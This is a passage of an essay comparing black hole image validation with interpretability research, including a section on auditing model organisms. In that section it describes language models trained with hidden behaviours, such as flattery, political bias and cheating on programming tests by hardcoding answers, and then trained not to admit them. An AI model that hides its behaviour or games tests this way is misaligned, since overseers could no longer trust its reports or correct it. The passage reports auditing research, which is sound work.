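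They developed their analysis on one group of equations and then wrote five predictions, with thresholds and scoring rules, into the code. Before training any networks on three new equations, they stored a timestamped record with a hash of the code, a short string that would change if anyone altered the code. The code then scored the predictions automatically. For comparison they used 23 other networks, 5 untrained and 18 that had learned different equations. A trained network had to do better than the 95th percentile of these, and for probes it had to do so by a fixed margin.

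The predictions were that:

- probes would recover every term of the equation better than they did from the comparison networks;
- this recovery would improve from the third layer to the fifth by more than it did in the comparison networks;
- individual features of a sparse autoencoder would match the terms better than in the comparison networks;
- probes would also recover the steepness and curvature of the solution better than in the comparison networks;
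- probes would not do better on the size of the solution, which almost any network represents.

All five predictions held, and 23 of 24 individual items passed. The clearest result was for the diffusion term in a version of the Burgers equation. Probes explained 99 percent of its variation in the trained networks, against 15 percent for the 95th percentile of the comparison networks. The one item that failed was the improvement between layers for an advection term, which the third layer already represented well. The last prediction makes the test more convincing because it would have failed if a scoring error had inflated every result.

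The new equations were similar to the old ones. Two of the three were variants of the Burgers equation, which Patil and colleagues had already used in development. The test is good evidence that they didn't select their claims to fit the new results, but weaker evidence that the claims hold for other kinds of equation, let alone other kinds of network.

The researchers also ran a check that they had not pre-registered, which they labelled as exploratory. They found that a simple formula based on position, time and the network's output could explain between 81 and 96 percent of the variation in the advection terms. The prediction about these terms was correct, but much of its success may only reflect that the last layer contains the output. The formula explained less of the variation in the diffusion terms, 36 to 70 percent, which leaves a stronger case that the network represents them separately.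 Pre-registration protected the prediction from hindsight, but the researchers still needed to look for other explanations of why it came true.

Preregistration is also harder to trust here than it usually is in astronomy. A team can't secretly observe M87 with a global array and then register its predictions, but this whole study took about three and a half hours on a single graphics card, so a team could run it before registering a plan. A timestamp shows that the plan existed on a certain date, but it can't rule out an earlier run. An outsider could solve this by choosing the test equations after the researchers register their plan.

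### Parallel interpretation of an ordinary network

No published study seems to have asked separate teams to interpret the same unit or circuit of a normally trained network without seeing each other's work. The teams in Marks and colleagues' study were looking for a planted objective, and Patil and colleagues worked as a single team. Colin and colleagues compared different people's descriptions of the same feature, but one group of researchers had chosen all the pictures those people saw. Agreement between them would show that people read the pictures in the same way, but not whether another method would have suggested a different interpretation.

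Such a study would be feasible. Organizers could give several teams the same weights, let each choose its own methods and forbid contact until all had finished. They would need something better than verbal labels to compare. If one team said that a unit detects dog noses and another said that it detects dark, shiny spots, it would be hard to tell whether they disagreed without an agreed definition of a feature. If both teams also had to predict the unit's response to a set of new images, including a black button and a pale nose, the organizers could run the network and see which team was right. The EHT's teams had no such check, because nobody could look at M87 directly to measure the ring's thickness.

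AI agents could make many teams affordable, but copies of one model would probably share many habits, such as which hypotheses they test first and what evidence they accept. Their $\rho$ in the formula above would be high, and a hundred copies might add little to the first few. Agents built on different models and restricted to different methods would be a better test, ideally alongside some human teams.

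## How black hole imagers chose regularizers using sources of known shape

The EHT's four blind teams all found a ring in M87, but each had chosen its imaging settings by judgment. For its published images, the collaboration replaced much of that judgment with a scripted search, which *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* describes. The astronomers invented sources of known shape, simulated the array's data for each, and kept only the settings that recovered the shapes well. They had particular reason to be careful because, as *Coloring Black Holes* (2026) points out, researchers had to write some of the imaging software specially for the EHT, which added to worries about artifacts.

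### Test data that resemble the real data

The test sources were a ring 44 microarcseconds across, a crescent of the same diameter that is brightest in the south, a disk 70 microarcseconds across, and two round blobs about 32 microarcseconds apart. The astronomers chose these sizes to match a pattern in the M87 data, where the signal drops sharply at two telescope separations and recovers to about 15 percent of the total brightness at separations in between. All four sources roughly reproduce this pattern, so the software can't use it to tell a ring from a disk. None matches the real data in every respect. For example, the ring and the disk look the same after half a turn, and the M87 measurements do not fit a source with that symmetry.

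The astronomers added a faint jet to each source, because M87 has one, and then simulated what the 2017 array would have recorded on each of its four observing days. They gave every telescope two random errors in signal strength, one that stayed fixed all night and one that changed from scan to scan. These errors were larger for the telescope in Mexico, which had performed erratically in the real observations. They also scrambled the phases, as the atmosphere does, and let some signal leak between polarizations. A second simulator, which models weather and pointing errors more directly, gave comparable results.

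Some combinations of measurements are unaffected by most of these telescope errors. If telescopes 1, 2 and 3 add unknown phase errors $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, the three pairs measure $\phi_{12} + e_1 - e_2$, $\phi_{23} + e_2 - e_3$ and $\phi_{31} + e_3 - e_1$. The errors cancel when these three measurements are added, and astronomers call the sum a closure phase. They form closure amplitudes from groups of four telescopes in a similar way. These combinations contain less information than the original measurements. For example, five sites give ten phases but only six independent closure phases.

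Imagers rely on self-calibration to use the rest of the data. The software adjusts its estimates of the telescopes' errors until the corrected data match a trial image as closely as possible, makes a new image from the corrected data, and repeats. If the trial image is wrong, this process can make the data falsely agree with it, and much of the later dispute is about this risk.

### The survey step by step

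The collaboration ran the search separately in three programs. DIFMAP uses CLEAN, while eht-imaging and SMILI use regularized maximum likelihood. For each program the procedure was as follows:

1. Make images of M87 and of all four test sources, for all four days, with every combination of settings on a grid.
2. Discard a combination if its image of M87 has a $\chi^2$ of 2 or more for the closure phases or the closure amplitudes on any day.
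3. Compare the remaining combinations' images of the test sources with the true shapes, and express each error as an equivalent amount of blur.
4. Average the blur over the four sources and keep the combinations that score below the array's resolution, about 25 microarcseconds. These form the Top Set.
5. Use the best-scoring combination for the program's main images of M87.

| Program | Combinations tried | Combinations in the Top Set | Share kept |
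|---|---|---|---|
| DIFMAP | 1,008 | 30 | 3.0% |
| eht-imaging | 37,500 | 1,572 | 4.2% |
| SMILI | 10,800 | 529 | 4.9% |

The grids are large because they include every combination of settings. For eht-imaging, the astronomers tried five values for the total brightness, three for the size of the starting image, four allowances for systematic error, and five weights for each of four regularizers, which gives $5 \times 3 \times 4 \times 5^4 = 37{,}500$ combinations. They deliberately included values they expected to work badly. DIFMAP's images tended to fail the $\chi^2$ limit, so the astronomers made the second step easier for it than for the other programs by first adding an extra 10 percent to the uncertainty of its data.

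The third step needs a measure of how much two images resemble each other. The collaboration used the normalized cross-correlation. To compute it, the software first rescales each image, subtracting the image's mean brightness from every pixel and dividing by the standard deviation. It then averages the products of matching pixels:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i\,y_i$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the rescaled brightnesses of pixel $i$ in the reconstruction and in the true image, and $N$ is the number of pixels. Identical patterns score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The software slides one image over the other and keeps the highest score, because the data do not determine the source's position.

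This score can't be compared directly between shapes. For example, suppose two round Gaussian blobs, 20 and 40 microarcseconds wide, each sit on a large dark background. Blurring both by 25 microarcseconds gives a correlation with the original of 0.90 for the small blob and 0.99 for the large one, although the loss of detail is the same. The astronomers therefore calculated how much blur would lower the correlation between the true image and its blurred copy to the observed score. A score of 0.95 corresponds to a blur of 19 microarcseconds for the small blob, which is within the limit, and 38 for the large one, which exceeds it.

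For each source, they took the median correlation over the four days so that one day with poor coverage could not determine the result. They then averaged the blur over the four sources. A combination that badly distorted one of the four shapes could still have entered the Top Set, since blurs of 18, 18, 18 and 40, for example, average 23.5.

The survey showed the astronomers which regularizers and other settings worked. In eht-imaging, every surviving combination included the entropy term, and 92 percent gave it the same weight. A starting image 60 microarcseconds wide always failed, while widths of 40 and 50 could work. DIFMAP and SMILI scored best with the source's total brightness set to 0.5 janskys, though the true value was 0.6, presumably because this error offset another one.

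All twelve main images of M87, one per program per day, contain a ring about 40 microarcseconds across that is brighter towards the south.

### Leaving out a shape

Settings chosen on four shapes might do well only on those four. To test for this, the astronomers left out each shape in turn, chose settings using the other three, and then used those settings to image the missing shape. For example, with settings chosen on the ring, the crescent and the double source, all three programs still produced a disk from the disk's data.

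This is good evidence that the settings do not turn every source into a ring. It is weaker evidence when the ring is the shape left out, because the settings were still selected using a crescent of the same diameter. Leaving one source out also can't test properties that all four share, such as their total brightness, small extent and lack of fine detail.

The collaboration partly filled this gap with a more realistic source, a frame from a computer simulation of gas around a black hole. The collaboration's method of measurement gives a ring diameter of 36.5 microarcseconds for an exact image of this source, and 38 ± 2 for the images from eht-imaging and SMILI. With DIFMAP's usual final blur of 20 microarcseconds, its images had no prominent ring and the measured diameter was 26 ± 20, so the procedure can miss a real ring.

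### Why the Top Set is not a probability distribution

The collaboration warns against reading the Top Set as 1,572 possible skies and treating the share that have a given feature as the probability that the feature is real, because the grid it searched was coarse and did not cover every choice in the imaging process.

The Top Set also depends on which values the researchers included in the grid. The four lowest weights for one sparsity term in eht-imaging each account for 22 to 24 percent of the survivors, so the choice among them hardly affected which combinations passed. Many of the 1,572 images are probably near-copies that differ in a setting that matters little. If the astronomers had tried ten such weights instead of five, the Top Set would have grown without any new evidence about M87. Anyone who surveys the settings of an interpretability method would have the same problem when counting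 results.

The Top Set gives a rough idea of how much the picture depends on the settings. The ring's diameter typically varied by about 1 microarcsecond across the set, less than the uncertainty of measuring it in a single image. The brightness of three knots in the lower half of the ring varied much more, and the collaboration says its analysis can neither confirm nor reject them. The collaboration could only put an upper limit of 20 microarcseconds on the ring's thickness.

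A narrow spread does not guarantee accuracy. In the crescent test, the brightest point was at 150 degrees, but eht-imaging and SMILI gave a median of 141 ± 5 degrees. The collaboration could detect this error only because it knew the true angle, which it would not know with real data. It concluded that it might be underestimating its uncertainty about this angle.

### The dispute over the M87 ring

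The most persistent challenge to the ring came from Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022). In *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole*, they reanalysed the public data and got a different picture, with a bright core, a knot about 33 microarcseconds away and a jet extending much further out. They argue that the ring is an artifact of gaps in the array's coverage and a narrow field of view.

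Miyoshi and colleagues start from the point-spread function, the pattern that the array would record from a single point of light. With so few telescopes, this pattern has strong false peaks, called sidelobes, beside the true one. They point out that the distance from the main peak to the first sidelobe about equals the ring's reported diameter. The array also lacks measurements of stripes about 40 microarcseconds apart. They argue that if the software may put light only inside a small window, leftover sidelobes can form a ring. They report making rings from simulated data of a single point.

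They also criticize the collaboration's survey for testing whether its settings reproduce the shapes in the test data but not what the settings produce from noise alone. They argue that settings chosen only for recovering shapes could strengthen the effects of the gaps. The criticism is fair, because the M87 survey contained no null control of the kind that microscopists use, and every test source was an extended object of roughly the expected size.

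The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration responded in June 2022 with a short statement, *Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data*. It attributed the reanalysis to a "flawed understanding" of the data and methods, and said that rings appear under a broad range of assumptions, including different fields of view. It added that the EHT's data do not constrain the large-scale jet. The survey supports this last point, because none of the Top Set images recovered the jet that the astronomers had put into the test sources, so the absence of a jet from the M87 images does not indicate an error.

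The earlier imaging paper also has some evidence about the gaps. When the astronomers removed both telescopes in Hawaii from the data, eht-imaging still produced a ring. Without the telescope in Mexico, it produced a ring with the bright side reversed, and without the sites in Chile or Spain it did poorly. An image made only from closure quantities, which telescope errors barely affect, showed a ring of the same diameter with the same side brighter. So the ring doesn't depend on most single sites or on the calibration of signal strength, but the picture needs the longest distances between telescopes.

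The statement also cites four outside analyses that recovered a ring, by Arras and colleagues, Carilli and Thyagarajan, Lockhart and Gralla, and Patel and colleagues. Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022), in *Comments on "Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data"*, dispute that any of them is independent. They have a point about at least two. Patel and colleagues set out to reproduce the collaboration's own image, which can catch mistakes but not a shared bias. Lockhart and Gralla asked how narrow the ring is, which presupposes a ring. Carilli and Thyagarajan used the traditional cycle of imaging and self-calibration, whose result can depend on the starting image. All four also used the 2017 observations, so none could test whether the gaps in that year's coverage had produced the ring.

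New observations could test whether gaps in the 2017 coverage had created the ring. In 2018 the Greenland Telescope joined the array and improved its coverage, especially in the north-south direction, which changed the point-spread function. The collaboration again found a ring of consistent diameter, though its brightest part had moved towards the southwest. If the 2017 gaps had created the ring, its size should probably have changed. Coverage changed only partially because most of the telescopes were the same, but the 2018 result is still better evidence than another analysis of the old data.

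In November 2026, Lai, Thyagarajan and colleagues addressed the field of view directly in *Independent interferometric observable confirms black hole shadow in M87\**. They made images with a diffusion model that receives only closure quantities, so it needs no self-calibration. They trained it mostly on ordinary photographs and used no astronomical images. Before using it on the real data, they tested each trained version on simulated data, and they changed nothing afterwards.

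According to Lai and colleagues, the earlier reanalysis had favoured a single elongated spot over a ring once the field was wider than about 120 microarcseconds. They used square fields 128, 225 and 450 microarcseconds wide and, on the day with the best data in each year (2017, 2018 and 2021), got a ring of consistent diameter at all three widths. The average diameter over all eight days was 42.2 ± 1.5 microarcseconds. The ring was less clear on some days with poorer data, and they suggest that this explains the earlier result, which had been demonstrated with data from 5 April 2017.

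This is the strongest reply so far to the argument about the field of view. A prior learned from photographs of animals and vehicles is unlikely to favor a ring of one particular size. The study is not fully independent of the earlier ones, since Thyagarajan is an author of both this study and one of the four reanalyses. Some of its results also support the critics. When Lai and colleagues gave eht-imaging a starting image 80 to 120 microarcseconds wide, where the collaboration had used 40, its pictures contained repeated phantom copies. The collaboration had rejected large starting images in its survey because they did badly on the test sources, but all of those sources were small.

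The combined evidence for a ring in M87 is now strong. The request for a noise-only test is still reasonable, because the test would measure how often the chosen settings produce a ring from data that contain only noise.

### Sagittarius A\* and its four groups of images

Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, is harder to image because it can change within minutes, while the array needs hours to collect data, and because gas between it and Earth scatters its light. Five teams independently made the first images in 2019, and some of them got images without a ring that also fit the data reasonably well.

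*First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results III* (2022) describes a later, larger survey with seven test sources: a ring, a ring with a moving bright spot, a crescent, a round disk, an elliptical disk, a single point and a double source. The astronomers made each one flicker about as much as Sagittarius A\* does. This time a combination of settings had to pass on every source, so a good average could no longer make up for a poor result on one of them. The astronomers also had to relax the limit on the correlation by 5 percent, because they were making still images of changing sources. For the main day, 7 April 2017, the Top Sets contained 1,626 of 8,400 combinations for DIFMAP, 5,594 of 112,320 for eht-imaging and 2,763 of 54,000 for SMILI.

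A fourth program, Themis, searches for the range of images that are probable given the data and a prior, so it did not need such a survey. After it corrected for scattering, all its images for that day contained a ring.

The other three programs agreed less completely. The astronomers sorted their images into four groups. Three contain rings that are brightest in the southwest, the northwest or the east, and the fourth contains the images without a clear ring. The fourth group made up about 3 percent of the total after correction for scattering. Its images fit the data acceptably, so the collaboration could not exclude them for poor fit and published them. The main picture is an average over all four groups, with each program weighted equally. Below it are the averages for each group, with bars showing the groups' relative sizes.

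Showing groups of possible images, with bars for the size of each group, presents an ambiguous result more honestly than a single best image, but the bars are easy to misread because the largest group is not necessarily the right one. When the astronomers imaged a simulated black hole whose brightest side they knew, most of the images showed a ring of about the right size, but in one set of results from the eht-imaging software, the most common group had its bright side in the wrong place.

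The other day's data, from 6 April, produced a fainter ring with a diagonal streak across it. The astronomers traced the streak to measurements between Chile and Mexico, where the signal had varied more than their model of the flickering allowed. Removing those measurements gave a cleaner ring, and so did combining the two days in Themis. The diagnosis is plausible, but researchers who look for faults mainly when a ring is unclear will end up with more rings in their images, whether or not the sky contains them.

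### Can choosing settings on known shapes favour the expected one?

The Sagittarius A\* survey provides direct evidence on this question, because the collaboration counted the rings before and after it selected the settings.

| Program | Rings among all combinations | Rings in the Top Set | How much likelier a ring-producing combination was to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIFMAP | 91% | 95% | about 2 times |
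| eht-imaging | 84% | 97% | about 6 times |
| SMILI | 60% | 98% | about 33 times |

The last column is calculated from the change in the odds. For SMILI, the odds of a ring rose from 60:40 to 98:2, or from 1.5 to 49, a factor of about 33. The selection clearly favoured settings that produce a ring from the real data. This may be because settings that can distinguish the test shapes also reveal a real ring, or because the selection, which used rings or crescents for three of its seven test sources, favoured settings that tend to produce rings.

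To decide between these explanations, the astronomers chose settings without using the single point, then applied them to the point's data. They did the same for the double source. If the settings tended to produce rings whatever the source, many of these images should have contained one. Rings appeared in about 9 percent of the images for the point and fewer than 1 percent for the double source, compared with 97 percent for Sagittarius A\*. For the ring and the crescent, at most 5 percent of any program's images lacked a ring, close to the 3 percent for Sagittarius A\*.

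This makes a strong general bias towards rings unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a bias that appears only with a shape nobody tried. A disk, for example, is a harder case than a point or a double source because it differs from a ring mainly in its centre. For a stricter test, the astronomers could choose the settings using only shapes without a hole, then apply them to the real data. If most of the images still showed a ring, selecting settings on rings could not have caused it.

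Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2024) were not persuaded. In *An Independent Hybrid Imaging of Sgr A\**, they again note that the ring's diameter, which they give as 48.7 ± 7 microarcseconds, matches the distance to the first sidelobe, 49.09 microarcseconds. This time they also report getting rings from data that contain only noise. Their own image is elongated from east to west, and its mismatch with the signal strengths is half that of the collaboration's image. The two images fit the closure quantities about equally well. Self-calibration can absorb a mismatch in signal strength but not in the closure quantities, so the better fit to the signal strengths is weak evidence for their image.

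The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration's *Response to An Independent Analysis of EHTC Imaging of Sgr A\** objects that the reanalysis by Miyoshi and colleagues ignores the source's rapid changes, presents only one image and begins by self-calibrating to a point source. It also disputes their test that made a ring out of noise, saying they had first calibrated the test data to a ring.

If so, the result closely resembles Einstein from noise, because telescope software that adjusts phases to match a ring can produce a ring. With five sites, the adjustment can set four of the ten phases freely at every moment. The test would then be a good warning about self-calibration, but weak evidence about programs that do not calibrate to a ring first. The collaboration did not report running its own programs on noise alone in either of its two replies, which would have been a more direct answer.

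### Inferring the strength of the prior

A survey treats the strength of a regularizer as a choice for the researcher to test. Newer methods treat it as another unknown to infer from the data. Tiede, Moses and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Interferometric Bayesian Imaging*, work with the probability

$$p(r, \phi, s \mid V) \;\propto\; \mathcal{L}(V \mid r, \phi, s)\; p(r \mid \phi)\; p(\phi)\; p(s)$$

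Here $V$ is the data, $r$ describes the image, $s$ contains the telescopes' errors, and $\phi$ contains the settings of the prior, such as the distance over which neighbouring pixels resemble each other. The factor $\mathcal{L}$ is the probability of the data given $r$, $s$ and $\phi$. The software draws many combinations of image, errors and settings in proportion to their probability given the data. If the model is right, the share of these images with some feature is the probability that the source has that feature. This method also removes the need to calibrate the data before making the image.

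Akiyama and colleagues describe how Themis already used the data to help determine the size and orientation of its image grid, which had only 5 by 5 brightness points for M87. Tiede and colleagues use many more pixels and rely on the inferred correlation length to keep the image from becoming too detailed. They validated the method on simulated sources of several known shapes but did not use those sources to choose its settings.

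Inference can't create information that the data lack. In the example of two pixels with a total of 10, this kind of method would improve on a single answer by returning a range of pairs, but the width of that range would come entirely from the prior on the difference between the pixels.

Estimates of the thickness of M87's ring still depend heavily on assumptions. The 2019 survey gave only an upper limit of 20 microarcseconds, while Tiede and colleagues report 9.3 ± 1.3 using a model that builds in physical expectations about how a black hole and the gas around it should look. According to AAS Nova's *Enhancing the Sharpest Images*, an April 2026 account of the work, the measurement does not involve a picture. Lai and colleagues, whose model does not assume a ring, got thicknesses from 11 to 36 microarcseconds on different days and concluded that these probably do not reflect the source.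 The figure from Tiede and colleagues is therefore reliable only if their physical model is reliable too.

Researchers have begun to test whether a prior suits the source. *When the Prior Is Wrong* (2026) compares a prior learned from simulations of gas around black holes with an expanded version that also allows extra patches of light. It measures how much extra light seems necessary to fit the data. For M87 on 5 and 6 April 2017, the amount was higher than for all but two of the simulated black holes. In those two cases the extra light appeared all over the image, as one would expect if the data did not constrain its position. For M87 it almost always appeared at the lower right. The M87 data therefore seem to contain something that the simulations lack, which might be a real feature of the source or an uncorrected error in the data.

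## Planting known answers inside neural networks

The EHT's astronomers could tell good imaging settings from bad ones because they tested them on sources they had invented. Interpretability researchers can similarly put a known answer into a network before they study it. They can build a small network around a circuit chosen in advance, so that they know the mechanism, meaning which components perform the computation and how they connect. They can also train a language model to have a particular behaviour, which makes it a model organism, but then they know only the behaviour. For example, they know that the model flatters its users, but not which of its activations cause the flattery.

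### Circuits written as programs

Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One example program calculates, at each position in a text, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". For the text "xacx", one layer of the compiled network marks each "x" with 1 and every other character with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, then averages the marks up to each position and gets 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Of the 14 dimensions in the network's activations, twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fraction, so an interpretability method that reports the fraction anywhere else is wrong.

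Compiled networks are tidier than any that ordinary training produces. Most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own dimensions, whereas trained networks seem to pack many features into shared dimensions. A method tuned on compiled networks might therefore work only when most of the weights are zero.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new transformers to carry out the same steps as the compiled ones. During training, they run a network on one input but replace one component's activations with those it has on another input. Suppose the input is "xacx" and the replacement marks come from "aaaa". The program would now output 0 everywhere, so the training penalizes the new network unless it does the same. Components outside the planned circuit could still do part of the computation, so they also swap those components' activations and penalize any change in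 the output. Their benchmark, *InterpBench*, contains 86 such networks, and in the 16 main ones the weights are distributed much more like those of ordinary networks.

The guarantee covers only the kinds of input used in training, and whether it holds depends on the test. When Gupta and colleagues replaced a component's activations with averages, only components in the circuit affected the output, but when they used zeros, components outside it did too. A component outside the circuit may add a constant to the output, which averaging preserves and zeroing removes. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, but add that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

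A later benchmark, from *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), labels the roles of 163 components in 84 of these circuits, so researchers can check explanations of what a component does, in addition to checking where the circuit is.

### Missed connections and misleading scores

An earlier evaluation, which used circuits found by hand, had found little difference between two ways of searching for circuits, ACDC and subnetwork probing. On InterpBench's networks, whose circuits are known, Gupta and colleagues found ACDC clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). But they noticed that gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. Subnetwork probing, unlike ACDC, relies on gradients, so part of the difference may come from how they planted the circuits. This also weakens their argument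 that a method which fails on such small networks will fail on large ones, because the small networks, though simpler, may be harder for some methods in a way that ordinary networks are not.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, used 17 of the networks to study the kinds of mistake circuit searches make. They counted the connections missed or invented by their own method, CircuitLasso, and by two established ones, EAP and EAP-ig. The three methods averaged about 3 to 3.6 errors per network. Missed connections accounted for 81 percent of CircuitLasso's errors, 75 percent of EAP-ig's and 72 percent of EAP's.

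CircuitLasso uses a sparsity penalty, the same sum of absolute values as in the two-pixel example, and Yin and colleagues say that it filters out weak connections. Such a prior should produce omissions. The other two methods score each connection and keep the highest scorers, so a looser cut-off would give them fewer omissions and more inventions.

Even when a method invents few connections, a noticeable share of those in its circuit diagram can be false. On average, CircuitLasso invented 0.44 connections and missed 1.90. For a circuit with five true connections, its diagram would then show about 3.5 connections, of which 3.1 would be correct and roughly one in eight false. The diagram would also lack 38 percent of the true connections, so a missing connection would be weak evidence that two components don't interact.

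Known circuits can also expose faults in faithfulness, the score researchers use when they have no ground truth. It measures how well a circuit reproduces the network's output after a researcher replaces the signals from the rest of the network. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, made altered copies of ten InterpBench circuits, keeping the size the same, and checked whether the version with the higher faithfulness score also better matched the network's answers on new inputs. In one task, with zeros as the replacement, the worse version scored higher in 72 percent of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered copy. The higher-scoring circuits matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often. With activations from other inputs as the replacement, the worse version scored higher in only 1 percent of comparisons, and the loss was negligible.

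The result for zeros may partly reflect the planting, since Gupta and colleagues had already found that zeroing disturbs these networks. But the problem also appeared in an ordinary pretrained model that completes a range of years, where faithfulness computed with zeros was higher for the worse circuit in 56 percent of comparisons with the circuit that researchers had found by hand. Geng and colleagues used activations from other inputs to decide which circuit was better, which gives faithfulness scores computed with such activations an advantage. Those scores were still wrong in some comparisons between altered circuits on all 14 tasks.

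### Hidden behaviours in 56 language models

Each InterpBench network is small and does one task. In large language models, researchers plant behaviours. AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some become defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to admit to it, using one of two methods, one of which worked better than the other. Every version shows its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama does.

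An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations. It ended each investigation by submitting ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of its investigations when it had only ordinary chat. It succeeded in 58.0 percent with the best tool, which doesn't look inside the model. That tool has a helper model write many varied openings, which the target model continues as plain text. With two similar tools, the agent succeeded in 53.2 and 51.6 percent of investigations.

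Tools that read or alter the model's activations helped much less. For models that had learned from documents and had the less effective training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. For models that had learned from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34 percent. With the more effective training, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 points lower with the tools than with ordinary chat. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

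They did help in particular cases. One planted behaviour was scepticism about laws regulating AI. In one version of the model, the agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts with chat, 8 of 16 with an SAE, and 15 of 16 with each of two tools that generate many prompts. In another case, the planted behaviour was cheating on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. The SAE revealed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that a tool can produce relevant evidence without helping the investigator, and add that this gap may narrow as agents improve. Their agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released in 2025, so the result is weaker evidence about what a stronger investigator could do with the same tools.

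The success rates are also hard to interpret on their own. With ten guesses, an agent could list common faults, and most such lists would include flattery. As in Marks and colleagues' blind game, every model had something to find, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

### Readable traces of the planting

A more basic objection is that planting a behaviour may leave marks that natural behaviours lack. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this on 33 model organisms in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran each organism and the model it came from on 10,000 unrelated web texts, subtracted one's activations from the other's, and averaged the differences over the texts, separately for each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words).

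Averaging activations over many texts brings out any shift that occurs on every text, because the variation between texts shrinks in the average, as the leftover noise does in the Einstein example. If the shift is 0.1 along some direction and the variation is typically 1, the shift is almost impossible to detect from a single text. Averaging over 10,000 texts reduces the variation to 0.01, a tenth of the shift. The shift is real because the activations, unlike the noise that produced Einstein, have not been aligned to a template.

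The shift was easy to read. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, it translated into words such as "culinary". Adding it to the model's activations made the model write about recipes in response to unrelated requests. With this information, an agent identified the general subject of the training for 82 percent of the organisms without sending any prompts, and for 91 percent when it could send five. The best agent without the information identified it for 39 percent with fifty prompts.

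Minder and colleagues suggest that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by favouring cakes whatever the input. To test this, they removed the shift while the models were running. Predictions on the training documents got worse in all three models, and predictions on unrelated text got better in two, as the explanation implies. They also found few or no traces after the broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot. A tool that does well on narrowly trained organisms may therefore be detecting recent training on one subject.

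They recommend mixing unrelated text into the training data. When half the training text was unrelated, none of their agents averaged above 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 means naming the general subject and higher grades require specific facts. But some of the models also learned the false facts less well.

### The same behaviour from different training

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, studied how much the method of planting a behaviour matters when the behaviour stays the same. They used seven training methods to give 61 small models one of three harmless quirks: the false cake facts, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. The most realistic method added the quirk to the data for a late stage of the model's original training, while the other six added it after that training. They also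 made 96 distilled variants by training a clean model on the answers of one that already had the quirk.

A model that shows its quirk more often is easier to catch, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Nearly all showed it at a rate within 6 percentage points of the most realistic version's. Differences in how easily a tool found the quirk should then come mostly from how the model acquired it.

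The training method made a large difference to how often activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led to the right quirk. They did so 41.1 percent of the time for directly trained models and 16.3 percent for distilled ones. The rate for the most realistic method was 10.8 percent. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, so the gaps are unlikely to be accidents of a particular training run. But the methods that gave the most readable models for one quirk often did not for another, and the ranking of methods sometimes changed with the underlying model.

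Szablewski and colleagues also found that adding unrelated data was a less reliable remedy than Minder and colleagues had suggested. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk substantially harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two, and made little difference in four.

The models have about a billion parameters and the quirks are trivial, so the percentages may not apply to a large model with a dangerous behaviour. Still, the variation is strong evidence against judging a tool by its score on one kind of model organism, because a researcher could make the same tool look good or bad by changing the training method.

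### Realism and its measurement

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that more realistic plants are not always harder to find. They argue that a good model organism should show its behaviour, keep the original model's abilities, and write and process text much as the original does. Many published organisms fail the last two criteria. In a set of 80 that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, written reasoning scored less than half of what the original model's would on the paper's measure of naturalness.

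When they examined 19 of the Lottery's models, the ones that had kept more of their general knowledge were easier to read with the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into likely next words (correlation 0.76). Damage from training can evidently hide a planted answer as well as expose it. In their own set of models with planted medical biases, the direction of the correlation depended on the bias. For a race bias, a related tool revealed more in models with better medical knowledge (correlation 0.49). For a gender bias, it revealed less in models with better chat ability (−0.40).

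Wang and colleagues advise against routinely mixing in chat data. In all six comparisons, it made the models' written reasoning less natural, for example by introducing bullet points. Their models also had almost no readable traces for the chat data to remove. They got better results by averaging the trained weights with the original ones. This restored most of the lost medical accuracy, and moderate averaging left the planted behaviour about as frequent as before.

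They call these relationships correlational and warn that people may train models to score well on the measures without making the models more realistic. One of the measures rates a model's activations as natural if Minder and colleagues' technique can't read the training subject from them. Anyone who selects model organisms by that measure is choosing ones on which the technique fails, and can't then use them to test it fairly.

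### Testing explanations of natural behaviour

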